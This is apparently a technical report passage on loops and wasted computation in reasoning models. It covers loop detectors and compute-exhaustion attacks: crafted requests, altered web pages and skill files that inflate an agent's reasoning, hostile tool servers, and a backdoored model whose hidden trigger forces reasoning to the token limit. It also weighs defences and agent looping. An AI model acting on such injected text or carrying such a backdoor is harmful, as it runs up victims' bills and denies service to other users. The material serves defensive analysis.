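The replacement detector combines repeated text with sudden rises in entropy. With its baseline set too low, it raised an alarm on about 93% of real responses. With the baseline set from healthy responses, about 60% of its alarms fell on responses that failed, while 38% of all responses failed. That is better than chance, but roughly four in ten alarms would still have interrupted a response that was going to be right.

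### Reading the hidden states

A detector can use the model's hidden states, the numbers from which the model computes the next token, to catch a loop before the wording starts to repeat. Duan and colleagues average the final layer's hidden states over each sentence and give the average to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means the sentence resembles those in loops.

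One high score may mean nothing, so they use a running-sum alarm called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". If xᵢ is the score for sentence i, the sum is:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. Scores above r raise the sum and scores below r lower it, but the sum never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum stays above a threshold for a set number of sentences in a row. In this invented example, r is −1, the threshold is 4 and the sum must stay above it for three sentences in a row.

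| Sentence | Score | Score minus r | Running sum | Sentences above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 3, alarm |

The high score at sentence 2 fades away, while the moderate scores from sentence 5 onwards add up.

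Duan and colleagues tested the alarm on statement loops from eight open models, using LoopBench tasks and greedy decoding. It went off before the exact repetition began in 64% to 76% of looping outputs, depending on the model. The average warning came 37 to 51 sentences ahead, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The alarm also went off in 24% to 34% of normal outputs. Without the rule about consecutive sentences, it caught 72% to 86% of loops early but also went off in 40% to 62% of normal outputs.

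The test set had similar numbers of looping and normal outputs, unlike real traffic. For DeepSeek's 7B model, the early-detection rate was 74% and the false-alarm rate was 24%. If 5% of requests loop, every 1,000 requests would produce 37 real alarms and 228 false ones. Only 14% of the alarms would be real, so restarting at every alarm would waste tokens in the earlier example.

Recognising a loop that has already formed is much easier. The same kind of classifier distinguished looping sentences from normal ones with at least 98% accuracy in every model tested. An operator could therefore check the response more closely after the early alarm, but wait for stronger evidence before stopping it.

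In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also use a linear classifier, but aim to catch repetition soon after it starts. Their software reads the hidden state at each blank line and normally acts after two flagged paragraphs in a row, or five if the paragraphs are very short. To train the classifier, they collected 1,000 reasoning traces from each model and used a separate language model to find paragraphs with nearly the same meaning as an earlier one.

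On DeepSeek's 7B model, the classifier labelled 90% to 94% of paragraphs correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 0.6, accuracy was 88% to 94% on three tests but 78% on the 2025 AIME. These rates are per paragraph, so they aren't directly comparable with Duan and colleagues' rates per response. The method also gives no advance warning of a loop.

The classifier can catch some loops even when the wording changes, though not always quickly. In one trace, the model kept returning to why its step-by-step addition of 6,270 and 3,737 gave 9,997 when the correct sum is 10,007. The classifier's score was still almost zero at paragraph 255, where the model restated a point from paragraph 209, but it had reached 1 by paragraph 430.

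Xie and colleagues measured how much of the text was repetition after repeated paragraphs began to follow one another. For the 7B model on AIME, 82% of later paragraphs were repeats at temperature 0, but only 14% were at temperature 0.6. A response that the software cuts off at temperature 0.6 may well have been about to stop repeating itself.

Both methods need access to the model's hidden states and a classifier trained for that model. Customers of a hosted service have neither, so only the provider can use these methods. Xie and colleagues estimate that their classifier slows generation by at most 0.4%.

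### Choosing a response

Every response to an alarm gives something up if the alarm is false.

| Response | Access needed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and return an error | The text as it arrives | The customer loses the answer |
| Cut the repeated text and continue | The ability to resume a partial response | Some useful reasoning |
| Remove the text from working memory | Control of the serving software | Some of the context |
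| Sample again | The text as it arrives | The tokens already used |

Stopping with an error is the simplest option, and an early error is better than one 25,000 tokens later. It suits a detector with very few false alarms, and Xie and colleagues' results show the danger of using it with a more sensitive detector. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy at temperature 0.6 with no detector, when the software only cut the response, and when it let the model continue after the cut.

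| Test | No detector | Cut only | Cut and continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.8% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| MATH-500 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 42.9% | 43.4% |

On GSM8K, cutting responses off without continuing them lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, so at least that share of all responses would have reached the right answer if left alone. The software recovered nearly all of this loss by adding an instruction to focus on the core problem, then allowing the model another 4,000 tokens, or 8,000 on AIME. Across the four tests, the full method shortened this model's responses by 3% to 20% at temperature 0.6. At temperature 0, where loops are more common, it shortened them by 25% to 54% on the three tests measured. Some responses looped again after the cut.

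After three repeats of a statement, Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and answer, and between 58% and 82% of outputs, depending on the model, finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens. Inserting the instruction at the early warning instead raised the rate by 2 to 8 percentage points. They did not measure whether the answers were right, so some models may have guessed.

When the software detects a loop, it can use an answer the model has already found. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, did this with models compressed to about two bits per weight. If the repeated text came before any answer, they ran the request on the uncompressed model instead. Accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B rose from 17.2% to 74.2%, but part of that gain came from problems the uncompressed model solved.

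Going back to an earlier point in the text helps less if nothing else changes. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a compressed 1.5B model in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring*. Their full method, which also blocked suspect phrases and resumed with different sampling settings, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.7% to 56.4% over 1,500 runs. In a smaller test on the same problems, going back alone scored 54.0%, compared with 55.2% for leaving the model alone. On the harder Omni-MATH test, even the full method made no difference.

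LoopGuard acts on the model's cache instead. When it detects a loop, it keeps only the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older text, and part of the recent text without the repeated blocks. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text. On prompts designed to cause loops, this cut the loop rate in two small models from at least 93.5% to at most 2.7%, with about five interventions per output.

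These results measure how varied and how long the outputs were, but not whether a rescued output contained the right data. On a separate question-answering test, accuracy was 53.6 with LoopGuard, compared with 50.5 with an ordinary full cache. LoopGuard protects only the first 32 tokens, so it could drop an important condition from a long prompt, and an operator should test it on prompts of realistic length. Xu and colleagues also warn that it may miss loops that repeat an idea in different words.

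### Retrying before changing the model

Of these responses, only sampling again discards the whole failed attempt. Jha compared it with other repairs on the pruned Ornith-1.5-122B. In one test, none of the 45 replies that reached the token limit had solved its problem, so stopping a loop there carried very little risk of losing a correct answer.

Jha began with a presence penalty of 1.5, counted over the last 20,480 tokens because many of the repeated blocks were too long for the usual 64-token window. On the 120 problems used for development, the number solved rose from 71 to 86, and the number of loops that ran to the limit fell from 44 to 25. On 124 other problems, the number solved rose from 74 to 80, a difference that could be due to chance. The weight edit had looked useful in development, but the edited model solved six fewer of those 124 problems than the unedited model.

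The software stopped any reply that triggered the text-matching rule and retried with a new random seed, up to three attempts in all. It also retried replies that reached the limit, but it kept finished answers whether they were right or wrong. With the presence penalty on, the model solved 89 of 130 new problems at the first attempt. Retries raised the total to 104 and took 45 extra attempts.

Jha added retries to the study only after testing a trained version of the model on the development problems, where running a model again rescued problems that had hit the token limit about as often as training did. The trained version added small corrections to the remaining experts and restored two experts per layer. With the same penalty and retries, it solved 116 of the 130 problems, but the run took 1.7 times as long. Without retries, it would have solved 100, fewer than the untrained model solved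 with them. Comparing the trained version with a single attempt by the untrained one would therefore have overstated the benefit of training.

Retries help less when almost every attempt loops. Jha repeated the test on two more pruned models, again with the penalty and up to three attempts.

| Pruned model | Solved with retries, of 130 | Solved with retries and training, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5-122B | 104 | 116 |
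| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 63 | 109 |
| Laguna-S-2.1 | 36 | 57 |

In the untrained Laguna model, 220 of 293 attempts ended in a loop, and 55 problems were still looping after the third attempt. The unpruned Laguna model never looped on these problems and solved 119, so an operator with enough memory to run it would do better not to prune the experts.

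## Inputs built to exhaust compute, and defences against them

An attacker who can make a model reason for 20,000 tokens can run up another company's bill or slow a service for its other users without breaking into anything.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of the main risks in software, calls this "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to any application that allows excessive and uncontrolled use of a language model. The entry covers floods of ordinary requests, very large inputs, unusually demanding requests, and copying a model by querying it many times. It also covers "denial of wallet", in which the attacker targets the victim's budget instead of the server. The risk was tenth on the 2025 list and is sixth on the 2026 one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

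Inputs that waste compute existed before reasoning models. According to Liu and colleagues, *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, a 2024 paper by Geiping and colleagues, pioneered an automated search for inputs that make a language model produce long, repetitive output. Those inputs were gibberish, so a simple filter could catch them. Reasoning models made the problem harder because they may work for a long time on an input that reads like a normal question.

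The attacker might be a user of the service, someone who controls a page, file or tool that the model reads, or someone who supplied the model. The attacker's position determines who pays for the extra compute and which defences can help.

### Attackers who use the service

In ReasoningBomb, the source of the server simulation described earlier, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary accounts on free or flat-rate plans. They trained a language model to write short, natural requests that make other models reason at length. They tested the requests on ten models, seven open and three commercial (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3).

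The reasoning models used an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens on requests of up to 256 tokens. Their responses were six to seven times as long as those to ordinary requests.

The study also reports about 287 output tokens per input token. This is a different kind of amplification and is easy to misread, because even a harmless 20-token question with a 1,400-token response has a ratio of 70. The ratio shows how little an attacker has to send, but the provider's extra cost depends on how much longer the response is than an ordinary one.

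Across the ten models, the hostile requests produced an average of 18,759 tokens, counting reasoning and answers, while problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, produced 11,926. A legitimate request to solve a hard problem can therefore put nearly two-thirds as much load on the server as an attack, so any defence based only on compute use will have trouble telling them apart.

### Attackers who control what the model reads

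Many applications give a model text from outside, such as web pages, documents or code. Someone who can edit that text can add work the user never asked for. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether such additions could make a model reason much longer while still answering the user's question correctly.

Here the attacker alters text that the application fetches when a user asks an ordinary question, and never contacts the model. Whoever pays for the application's tokens pays for the extra reasoning. Most commercial services hide the reasoning, so the user may notice only that the answer took longer.

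The headline 46-fold increase comes from OpenAI's o1 model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The table shows o1's results on all five tasks, the last three of which are puzzles about long stories.

| Task | Reasoning tokens, ordinary text | Reasoning tokens, altered text | Increase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100% → 100% |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91% → 95% |
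| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times | 34% → 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 74% → 72% |

The altered text led to between 7,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens on every task. The increase looks largest on SQuAD because those questions normally need almost no reasoning. The absolute number is more useful for estimating cost. At the invented price used earlier, $10 per million tokens, the attack adds about seven cents per question, which matters only if many users ask about the altered page.

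The other eight models also reasoned longer, by 13 to 39 times on SQuAD. DeepSeek-R1 was much less affected on the story puzzles, where the length of its reasoning at most roughly doubled. Answers mostly stayed as accurate as before, but Claude 3.7's accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

Newer models don't seem to resist these attacks better. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These totals include the reasoning each model would do without an attack, so part of the difference may come from newer models reasoning longer in general.

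Kumar and colleagues also tested three coding agents on 90 small programming projects. In each project they altered a README file, a code file or a skill file, which contains reusable instructions that the agent loads for a type of task. Altering the skill file had the largest effect on all three agents.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, ordinary → altered skill file | Output tokens, ordinary → altered skill file |
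|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 (4.3 times) | 2,657 → 9,929 (3.7 times) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 (2.8 times) | 2,495 → 10,545 (4.2 times) |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 (12.7 times) | 182 → 389 (2.1 times) |

The finished programs passed all their tests in every case, so a developer checking only the result would have found nothing wrong. (The abstract gives an increase of up to 17 times for coding agents, but the detailed results and the conclusion give 12.7.)

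Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code is the most robust of the three agents. That is true of its reasoning tokens, but altered skill files increased its output tokens more than Codex's. The agents did some of the unwanted work by writing extra files, and the customer pays for those tokens too. With altered README or code files, Claude Code's reasoning tokens rose by at most 42%, while its output tokens more than doubled. An operator who tracks only reasoning tokens would miss most of the increase.

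A tool can waste even more compute, because an agent may call it several times in one task. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who runs a tool server, the program that carries out an agent's tool calls and returns the results. In tests of six models on 464 tasks that normally need only one tool, the hostile servers drew the agent into a long series of wordy calls before returning the correct result.

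The abstract reports costs up to 658 times higher. That figure refers to output tokens for Mistral Large on one of the two sets of tasks, where the average rose from 87 to 57,255. At $10 per million tokens, that's an increase from about a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. The model with the smallest multiple, 65.5, went from 1,298 to 85,037 tokens, which is more than Mistral Large used under attack. As with OverThink, the multiple depends heavily on how few tokens the task normally uses.

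Each model reply in this study was limited to 16,384 tokens, but this didn't keep the total low, because six replies at the limit add up to 98,304 tokens. The agents still completed 76% to 96% of the tasks, compared with 84% to 100% using the ordinary servers. Zhou and colleagues used simple tasks in a simulator, so the figures may not carry over to commercial agents, which often have their own limits on calls and spending.

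### Attackers who supplied the model

Anyone can publish a modified version of an open model, and a company that runs it on its own servers may not know what has changed. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger makes the model keep reasoning until it reaches the token limit, but the model otherwise works normally.

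Researchers altered four open reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters so that a trigger in the input would lengthen their responses, then tested them on three sets of mathematics questions. With the trigger present, every response reached the token limit. But the limit was only 4,000 tokens, and the unmodified models also reached it on up to 14% of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two of the models with a limit of 20,000 tokens, and added AIME problems.

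| Model | Responses at the limit, unmodified | Responses at the limit, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini reasoning model | 0.6–13.3% | 93.3–98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0–16.7% | 100% |

The ranges cover the four sets of questions, and the highest rates for the unmodified models come from the AIME. On the school-level problems in GSM8K, the Llama model's average response grew 28-fold, from 709 to 20,000 tokens. A few of the Phi model's responses ended early, so "deadlock" slightly overstates the effect on that model.

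Ordinary quality tests would probably not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the altered models scored within about three points of the originals on six benchmarks with 500 questions each, and some scores went up. An earlier comparison with 50 questions showed a ten-point drop on one benchmark, but the drop disappeared in the larger test.

### Why repetition detectors aren't enough

A detector that looks for repeated text will miss most of these inputs, because they don't make the model repeat itself. Liu and colleagues aimed for reasoning that resembles genuine work on a hard problem. Many of the responses they caused evidently ended by themselves, since the average length was well below the roughly 32,000 tokens at which one of their test models repeatedly stopped. In the OverThink study, the model does real work that the user didn't want.

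Detectors designed to recognise hostile requests did little better. Liu and colleagues combined a test for unnatural text with a GPT-4o check for requests that seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. This filter flagged every input from two older attack methods and none of the ordinary requests, but only 0.2% of ReasoningBomb's. They also had GPT-4o judge the first 2,000 tokens of each response. Flagging any request that failed either the filter or this second check caught 1.6% of the hostile requests, along with 1.1% of legitimate AIME problems.

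Suppose a service for mathematics students receives 100 hostile requests and 900 honest contest problems. At those rates, the checks would flag one or two of the hostile requests and about ten of the honest ones, which would make the alarms useless.

Zhou and colleagues had similar results with hostile tool servers. They tested prompting the agent to consider whether its own behaviour was suspicious, and two models trained to recognise unsafe content. Each of the three methods flagged fewer than 3% of the runs. A wasteful tool call contains no harmful content for the safety models to detect.

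The backdoored models are the exception. In the sample responses that Zhang and colleagues print, the text soon becomes short, repeated phrases of hesitation, which simple text matching should catch. They argue that checking for repetition would slow down every request and that a more advanced attack could avoid obvious repeats. The first objection is weak, because Xie and colleagues estimated a slowdown of at most 0.4% for their own classifier. The second is reasonable, because the other attacks do avoid obvious repeats.

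### How much capacity hostile requests take

The effect on other users depends on how many requests are hostile and how much more computing time each one needs. If h is the hostile fraction of requests, and a hostile request takes r times as long as an ordinary one, then:

hostile share of computing time = h × r / (h × r + 1 − h)

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, 10% of the requests were hostile and took 64.3% of the computing time with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Solving for r gives:

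r = (0.643 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.357) ≈ 16

Each hostile request therefore took about as much time as 16 ordinary ones. Serving the ordinary traffic at the same speed would take 2.8 times (1/0.357) as much hardware as it needs without the hostile requests.

If every hostile request ran to the limit, halving the limit to 16,000 would halve r to about 8. The hostile share would then be 0.81/(0.81 + 0.9), or 47%. Liu and colleagues measured a share of 57.2% at this limit, and also tested two lower ones. The table gives their results with 10% hostile traffic and the value of r that each share implies.

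| Token limit | Hostile share of computing time | Implied r | Ordinary requests served per minute, without → with hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16.2 | 8.52 → 4.28 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12.0 | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 | 9.65 → 6.90 |

Halving the limit helped less than the simple calculation predicts because r did not always halve with it. Lowering the limit from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens reduced r by only a quarter, presumably because some hostile requests finished before 32,000 anyway. Lowering it from 8,000 to 4,000 halved r, as expected if nearly all hostile requests were running to the limit.

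The factor of 16 is approximate. If hostile requests take 64.3% of the time, ordinary throughput should fall by about 64%, but in the simulation it fell by 49.8%. Calculating r from the fall in throughput instead gives about 9. The two methods nearly agree at the 4,000 limit, giving 3.4 and 3.6, but differ more as the limit rises. This may be because the simulation used only 100 requests at a time, so the result could depend on which questions the hostile requests replaced. The small number matters even more at 1% hostile traffic, where the hostile share of 20.7% implies an r of 26 but is based on a single hostile request.

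The result also depends heavily on the ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues used short factual questions, which need about the least computing of any requests a reasoning model receives. The next table applies the formula to other kinds of traffic, still with 10% of requests hostile, using the token averages from the study's main tests as a rough guide to computing time.

| Ordinary traffic | r | Hostile share of computing time |
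|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, as simulated | 16 | 64% |
| The study's mix of ordinary requests | 6.5 | 42% |
| AIME problems | 1.6 | 15% |

An attack that halves the capacity of a general chatbot would barely affect a service for hard mathematics, but that service would already be paying for the hardware to handle long reasoning.

The simulated server handled one request at a time, while real servers usually process many together. Zhou and colleagues measured how hostile tool servers affect a machine running 25 tasks at once. An ordinary workload on the same machine slowed by about half on average, and by 66% in the worst case. The hostile runs also filled 35% to 74% of the memory that holds the text of requests in progress, while ordinary runs filled less than 1%. In the same test, a version of OverThink that affected a single reply slowed the other work only slightly. Processing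 requests together evidently doesn't protect a server when each hostile run is long enough.

### What each defence stops, and whom it hurts

OWASP's entry lists 15 countermeasures, but several address other problems, such as stolen models. A limit on input size blocks oversized inputs but not ReasoningBomb's requests, which are a few hundred tokens long. The table covers the measures most relevant to long reasoning.

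| Defence | What it does | Who else may be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Caps the cost of one reply, whatever caused it | People with hard questions |
| Compute quota | Stops one account from using far more than its share | Heavy users, and people whose agent reads a hostile page |
| Fair scheduling | Keeps other users from waiting behind a hostile request | People with long tasks at busy times |
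| Filtering outside content | Removes some hostile text before the model reads it | People who needed the text it removed |
| Checking a model's origin | Reveals hidden changes to a known model | People who rely on modified versions |

A token limit is the only one of these defences that works against an attacker in any of the three positions, but it also restricts ordinary requests. In the simulation, lowering the limit from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the ordinary requests served under attack from 4.28 to 4.36 per minute, a gain of 2%. A limit of 8,000 raised the figure to 5.73, but Qwen3-32B needs about 12,700 tokens for the average AIME problem. Liu and colleagues also consider low limits impractical for many reasoning services. An operator who has chosen a limit to suit ordinary use, as described earlier, probably shouldn't lower it much just because an attack is possible, though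 lowering it temporarily during an attack is easier to justify.

For agents, the limit has to cover the whole task. Zhou and colleagues tested caps on total tokens and on the number of tool calls. Both limited how much an attack could consume, but most of the attacks still used up whatever the cap allowed. Even so, the caps are useful because the operator knows the most a single task can consume.

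Quotas work better when they limit compute instead of requests. OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests per user, which stops floods but counts a hostile request the same as an ordinary one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B used about 1,400 tokens per short factual question and 19,700 per hostile request. With a limit of 100 requests a day, an ordinary user would use around 140,000 tokens and an attacker almost 2 million. With a limit of 140,000 tokens, the ordinary user could still ask 100 questions, but the attacker would run out after seven requests. The token limit would also restrict legitimate users with harder questions, such as a student doing AIME problems, who would run out after 11.

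A more generous allowance hurts fewer honest users and still limits the damage. If a tenth of the accounts are hostile and each account is limited to three times an ordinary user's average use, the hostile accounts can take at most 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the computing time. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with several accounts, so the effectiveness of a quota on a free plan depends on how well the provider can stop people from opening extra accounts.

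A quota can also hurt the victim of an attack, because the extra tokens an agent uses after reading a hostile page count against the user's allowance. The quota limits the provider's loss, but the attacker still denies that user service once the allowance runs out. An alert when a task uses far more tokens than usual would disrupt the user less than a hard stop.

Fair scheduling divides the server's time between users instead of serving requests in the order they arrive. OWASP advises operators to keep any single user or request from taking too many resources. For example, a server might have ten users who always have a request waiting, one of them hostile, with each hostile request taking 16 times as long as an ordinary one. Handling one request from each user in turn would give the hostile user about 64% of the server's time. Giving each user equal time would cut that to 10% and let the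 others get two and a half times as much work done.

This kind of scheduling seems the most promising defence for a provider with a fixed set of machines, because it doesn't require judging who is hostile. Liu and colleagues simulated only a queue served in order of arrival, so their results don't show how well it would work in practice. Someone with a long but legitimate task would wait longer when the server is busy, and hostile requests could still use idle capacity, so the electricity bill may hardly change. Scheduling also doesn't help a company that rents a model by the token.

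Published results on filtering outside content, the natural defence against hostile pages and files, are discouraging. Kumar and colleagues tried three products designed to detect malicious inputs (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard), and none flagged the altered text. They then had GPT-4o remove everything irrelevant to the user's question. Against one version of the attack, this brought reasoning back to its normal length, but accuracy was 30% or 40% (both figures appear in the paper), down from 60% without an attack. Against another version, the model still reasoned about six times as long as usual and got every question wrong.

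Having a model paraphrase the text worked better. Reasoning ranged from half to one and a half times the normal amount, and accuracy was 40% to 50%. However, every accuracy score is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the test used very few questions. Accuracy was 100% with the attack and no defence, well above the 60% with neither, so chance must play a large part. The test shows that filters can fail and can damage answers, but not how often.

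Kumar and colleagues suggest two other defences that they didn't test. The first is to set the reasoning limit using only the user's question, which the attacker can't change. That would suit a chatbot answering simple questions from web pages, but it would work less well for a request like "fix the bug in this project", because the difficulty depends on the files. The second is to check whether the reasoning is still relevant to the user's question. The provider can do this, but a customer who can't see the reasoning can't.

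Customers can still look at token counts. A jump from the usual 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440 on a question, or from 87 tokens to 57,255 on a tool call, is easy to spot. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with an ordinary baseline for this reason, and OWASP recommends monitoring for unusual resource use. Such a check identifies which page or tool to block once the first few inflated runs have happened. It won't help much with tasks whose token use already varies a lot, which includes most programming.

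The best protection against backdoored models is to know where a model came from. An operator can download it from the original developer and compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer publishes. Any change to the weights changes the checksum, even if the model still performs well on benchmarks. This check doesn't help if the original developer added the backdoor. It also can't verify fine-tuned or compressed versions, because their weights legitimately differ from the original's. An operator who needs such a version can make it in-house or get it from a trusted publisher, and in either case keep a token limit and a repetition detector in place.

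Zhang and colleagues tried to counter the backdoor with two prompts for concise reasoning and a method that skips the reasoning stage, but every response still reached the length limit when the trigger was present.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All four studies are experiments in which researchers attacked models on their own machines, a simulated agent, or commercial services with a small number of requests. The studies show that the attacks can work, but not that anyone is using them.

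A high place in the OWASP ranking doesn't show how many attacks have occurred either. Prompt injection, in which hostile text changes what a model does, tops the 2026 list despite few known incidents, according to the title of a report by Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

OWASP's references include a related real incident at Sourcegraph, which makes code-search tools, involving manipulated API limits and denial of service. It fits the broad definition of unbounded consumption, but tampering with limits is different from sending an input that lengthens reasoning. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 AP story in which DeepSeek said it had suffered "large-scale malicious attacks", which could describe many kinds of attack, including an ordinary flood of traffic.

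It is not known whether anyone has used long-reasoning inputs against a working service. A lack of reports would be weak evidence that nobody has, because these attacks are easy to miss. A hostile request can look like a hard question, and when the model reads a hostile page, the user still gets a correct answer, with a slightly larger bill. An operator who notices the cost may blame an accidental loop. Operators who kept the input, the outside content and the token counts of the most expensive requests could at least tell attacks from accidents afterwards.

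## How agents loop and overspend

An agent can use far more tokens than a single reply because its harness keeps calling the model until the task ends. Hostile tool servers exploit this, but agents also overspend without an attacker. Some repeat tool calls whose results they already have, some keep retrying a step that fails, and some take on more work than the user wanted.

MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 catalogue of how groups of cooperating agents fail, includes repeated steps and missed stopping conditions. The most detailed measurements of repetition are in the DeLoop paper, in which Chen and colleagues counted repeated calls by Qwen, Llama and Gemini agents.

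### What counts as a looping action

A looping action is a repeated tool call that gets the same result as before. In symbols, step t of a run is a looping action if:

callₜ = callᵢ and resultₜ = resultᵢ, for some i < t

The comparison ignores spacing and the order of a call's arguments, but the results must match byte for byte. The earlier step can be anywhere in the run.

In the server-grid run described earlier, the agent kept searching for the next unvisited server without marking the one it had found. The table shows its searches, all starting from row 3, column 0. The last row is invented.

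| Search | Result | Looping action? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Server at 3,0 | No |
| Second, after other work | Server at 3,0 | Yes |
| Third | Server at 3,0 | Yes |
| Fourth, after marking 3,0 as visited | Server at 3,4 | No |

The fourth search doesn't count because marking the server changed the grid, so the same call returned a server the agent hadn't dealt with yet. But the rule will miss every loop if a tool adds the current time to each result, because no two results will match.

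A run counts as looping if it contains at least one looping action, so these loop rates measure a milder problem than a reply that repeats itself until the token limit. If each action had a 5% chance of repeating an earlier one, 54% of 15-action runs would contain a loop. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 looping actions, and every run had a 30-turn limit.

A looser rule would flag a lot of useful work. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B nearly repeated an earlier call in about three-quarters of its runs, for example by searching again with a slightly different argument. These near-repeats were more common on the tasks it solved.

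### How shortening the history causes repeats

A long run can produce more text than the model can handle at once, so the harness may replace the older part with a summary. The main tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the task and the six most recent messages, and the model summarized the rest.

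| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows cover only tasks long enough to trigger a summary, which for these models happened at 1,400 tokens. The paper also reports a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that figure compares these longer tasks with all tasks. On the same tasks, the increase is 1.9-fold. Summaries made no difference to Llama, which already looped often. Both summary thresholds are very low for a working agent, so the effect may be smaller in products that keep more of the history.

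To find out why summaries matter, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's runs, each ending just before the agent's next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the most recent completed call and its result and one without it, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The agent immediately repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

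The two versions differed only in the record, so this is good evidence that losing a record causes repeats. The repeats also look less like a malfunction, because searching the grid is reasonable if nothing in the history shows that the agent has already done it.

Leaving a record out removes more information than summarizing it. In a related test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the full record and 43.3% of the time with no record. When the summary included a one-line statement of the call and its result, the rate was 16.5%. A good summary should therefore prevent many repeats, but in full runs the agent still looped 52.0% to 62.7% of the time when its summaries included an explicit record of past actions. The records may have missed some calls, and even a small chance of repeating at each step adds up over a run.

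Keeping the full history in context doesn't prevent loops, since 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's full-history runs had one. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose full text was still in the context, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had summarized. The increase over full-history runs therefore came from repeating summarized calls.

The agent seems more likely to repeat a call as newer text accumulates after it. At 150 points where the agent had looped in another set of runs, it repeated a call 4.9% of the time when the history ended right after that call, and 16.5% of the time later in the run, with the call still on record. Part of the difference comes from choosing points where the agent was known to loop.

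### Why looping runs fail more often

Chen and colleagues compared six models on runs that used summarized histories. In every model, runs with a loop failed more often than runs without one.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
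| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

This large gap doesn't show that loops cause failure, because a hard task can make an agent both loop and fail. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, which gives the agent more chances to loop. With summarized histories, about 4% of Qwen3-8B's first five actions were loops, compared with 43% of its sixteenth to twentieth.

With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs that contained a looping action, but twice as high in runs where the agent repeated a call and got a new result. Those repeats gave the agent new information, so their link with failure probably arises because harder tasks need more of them. Task difficulty could also explain much of the link between loops and failure.

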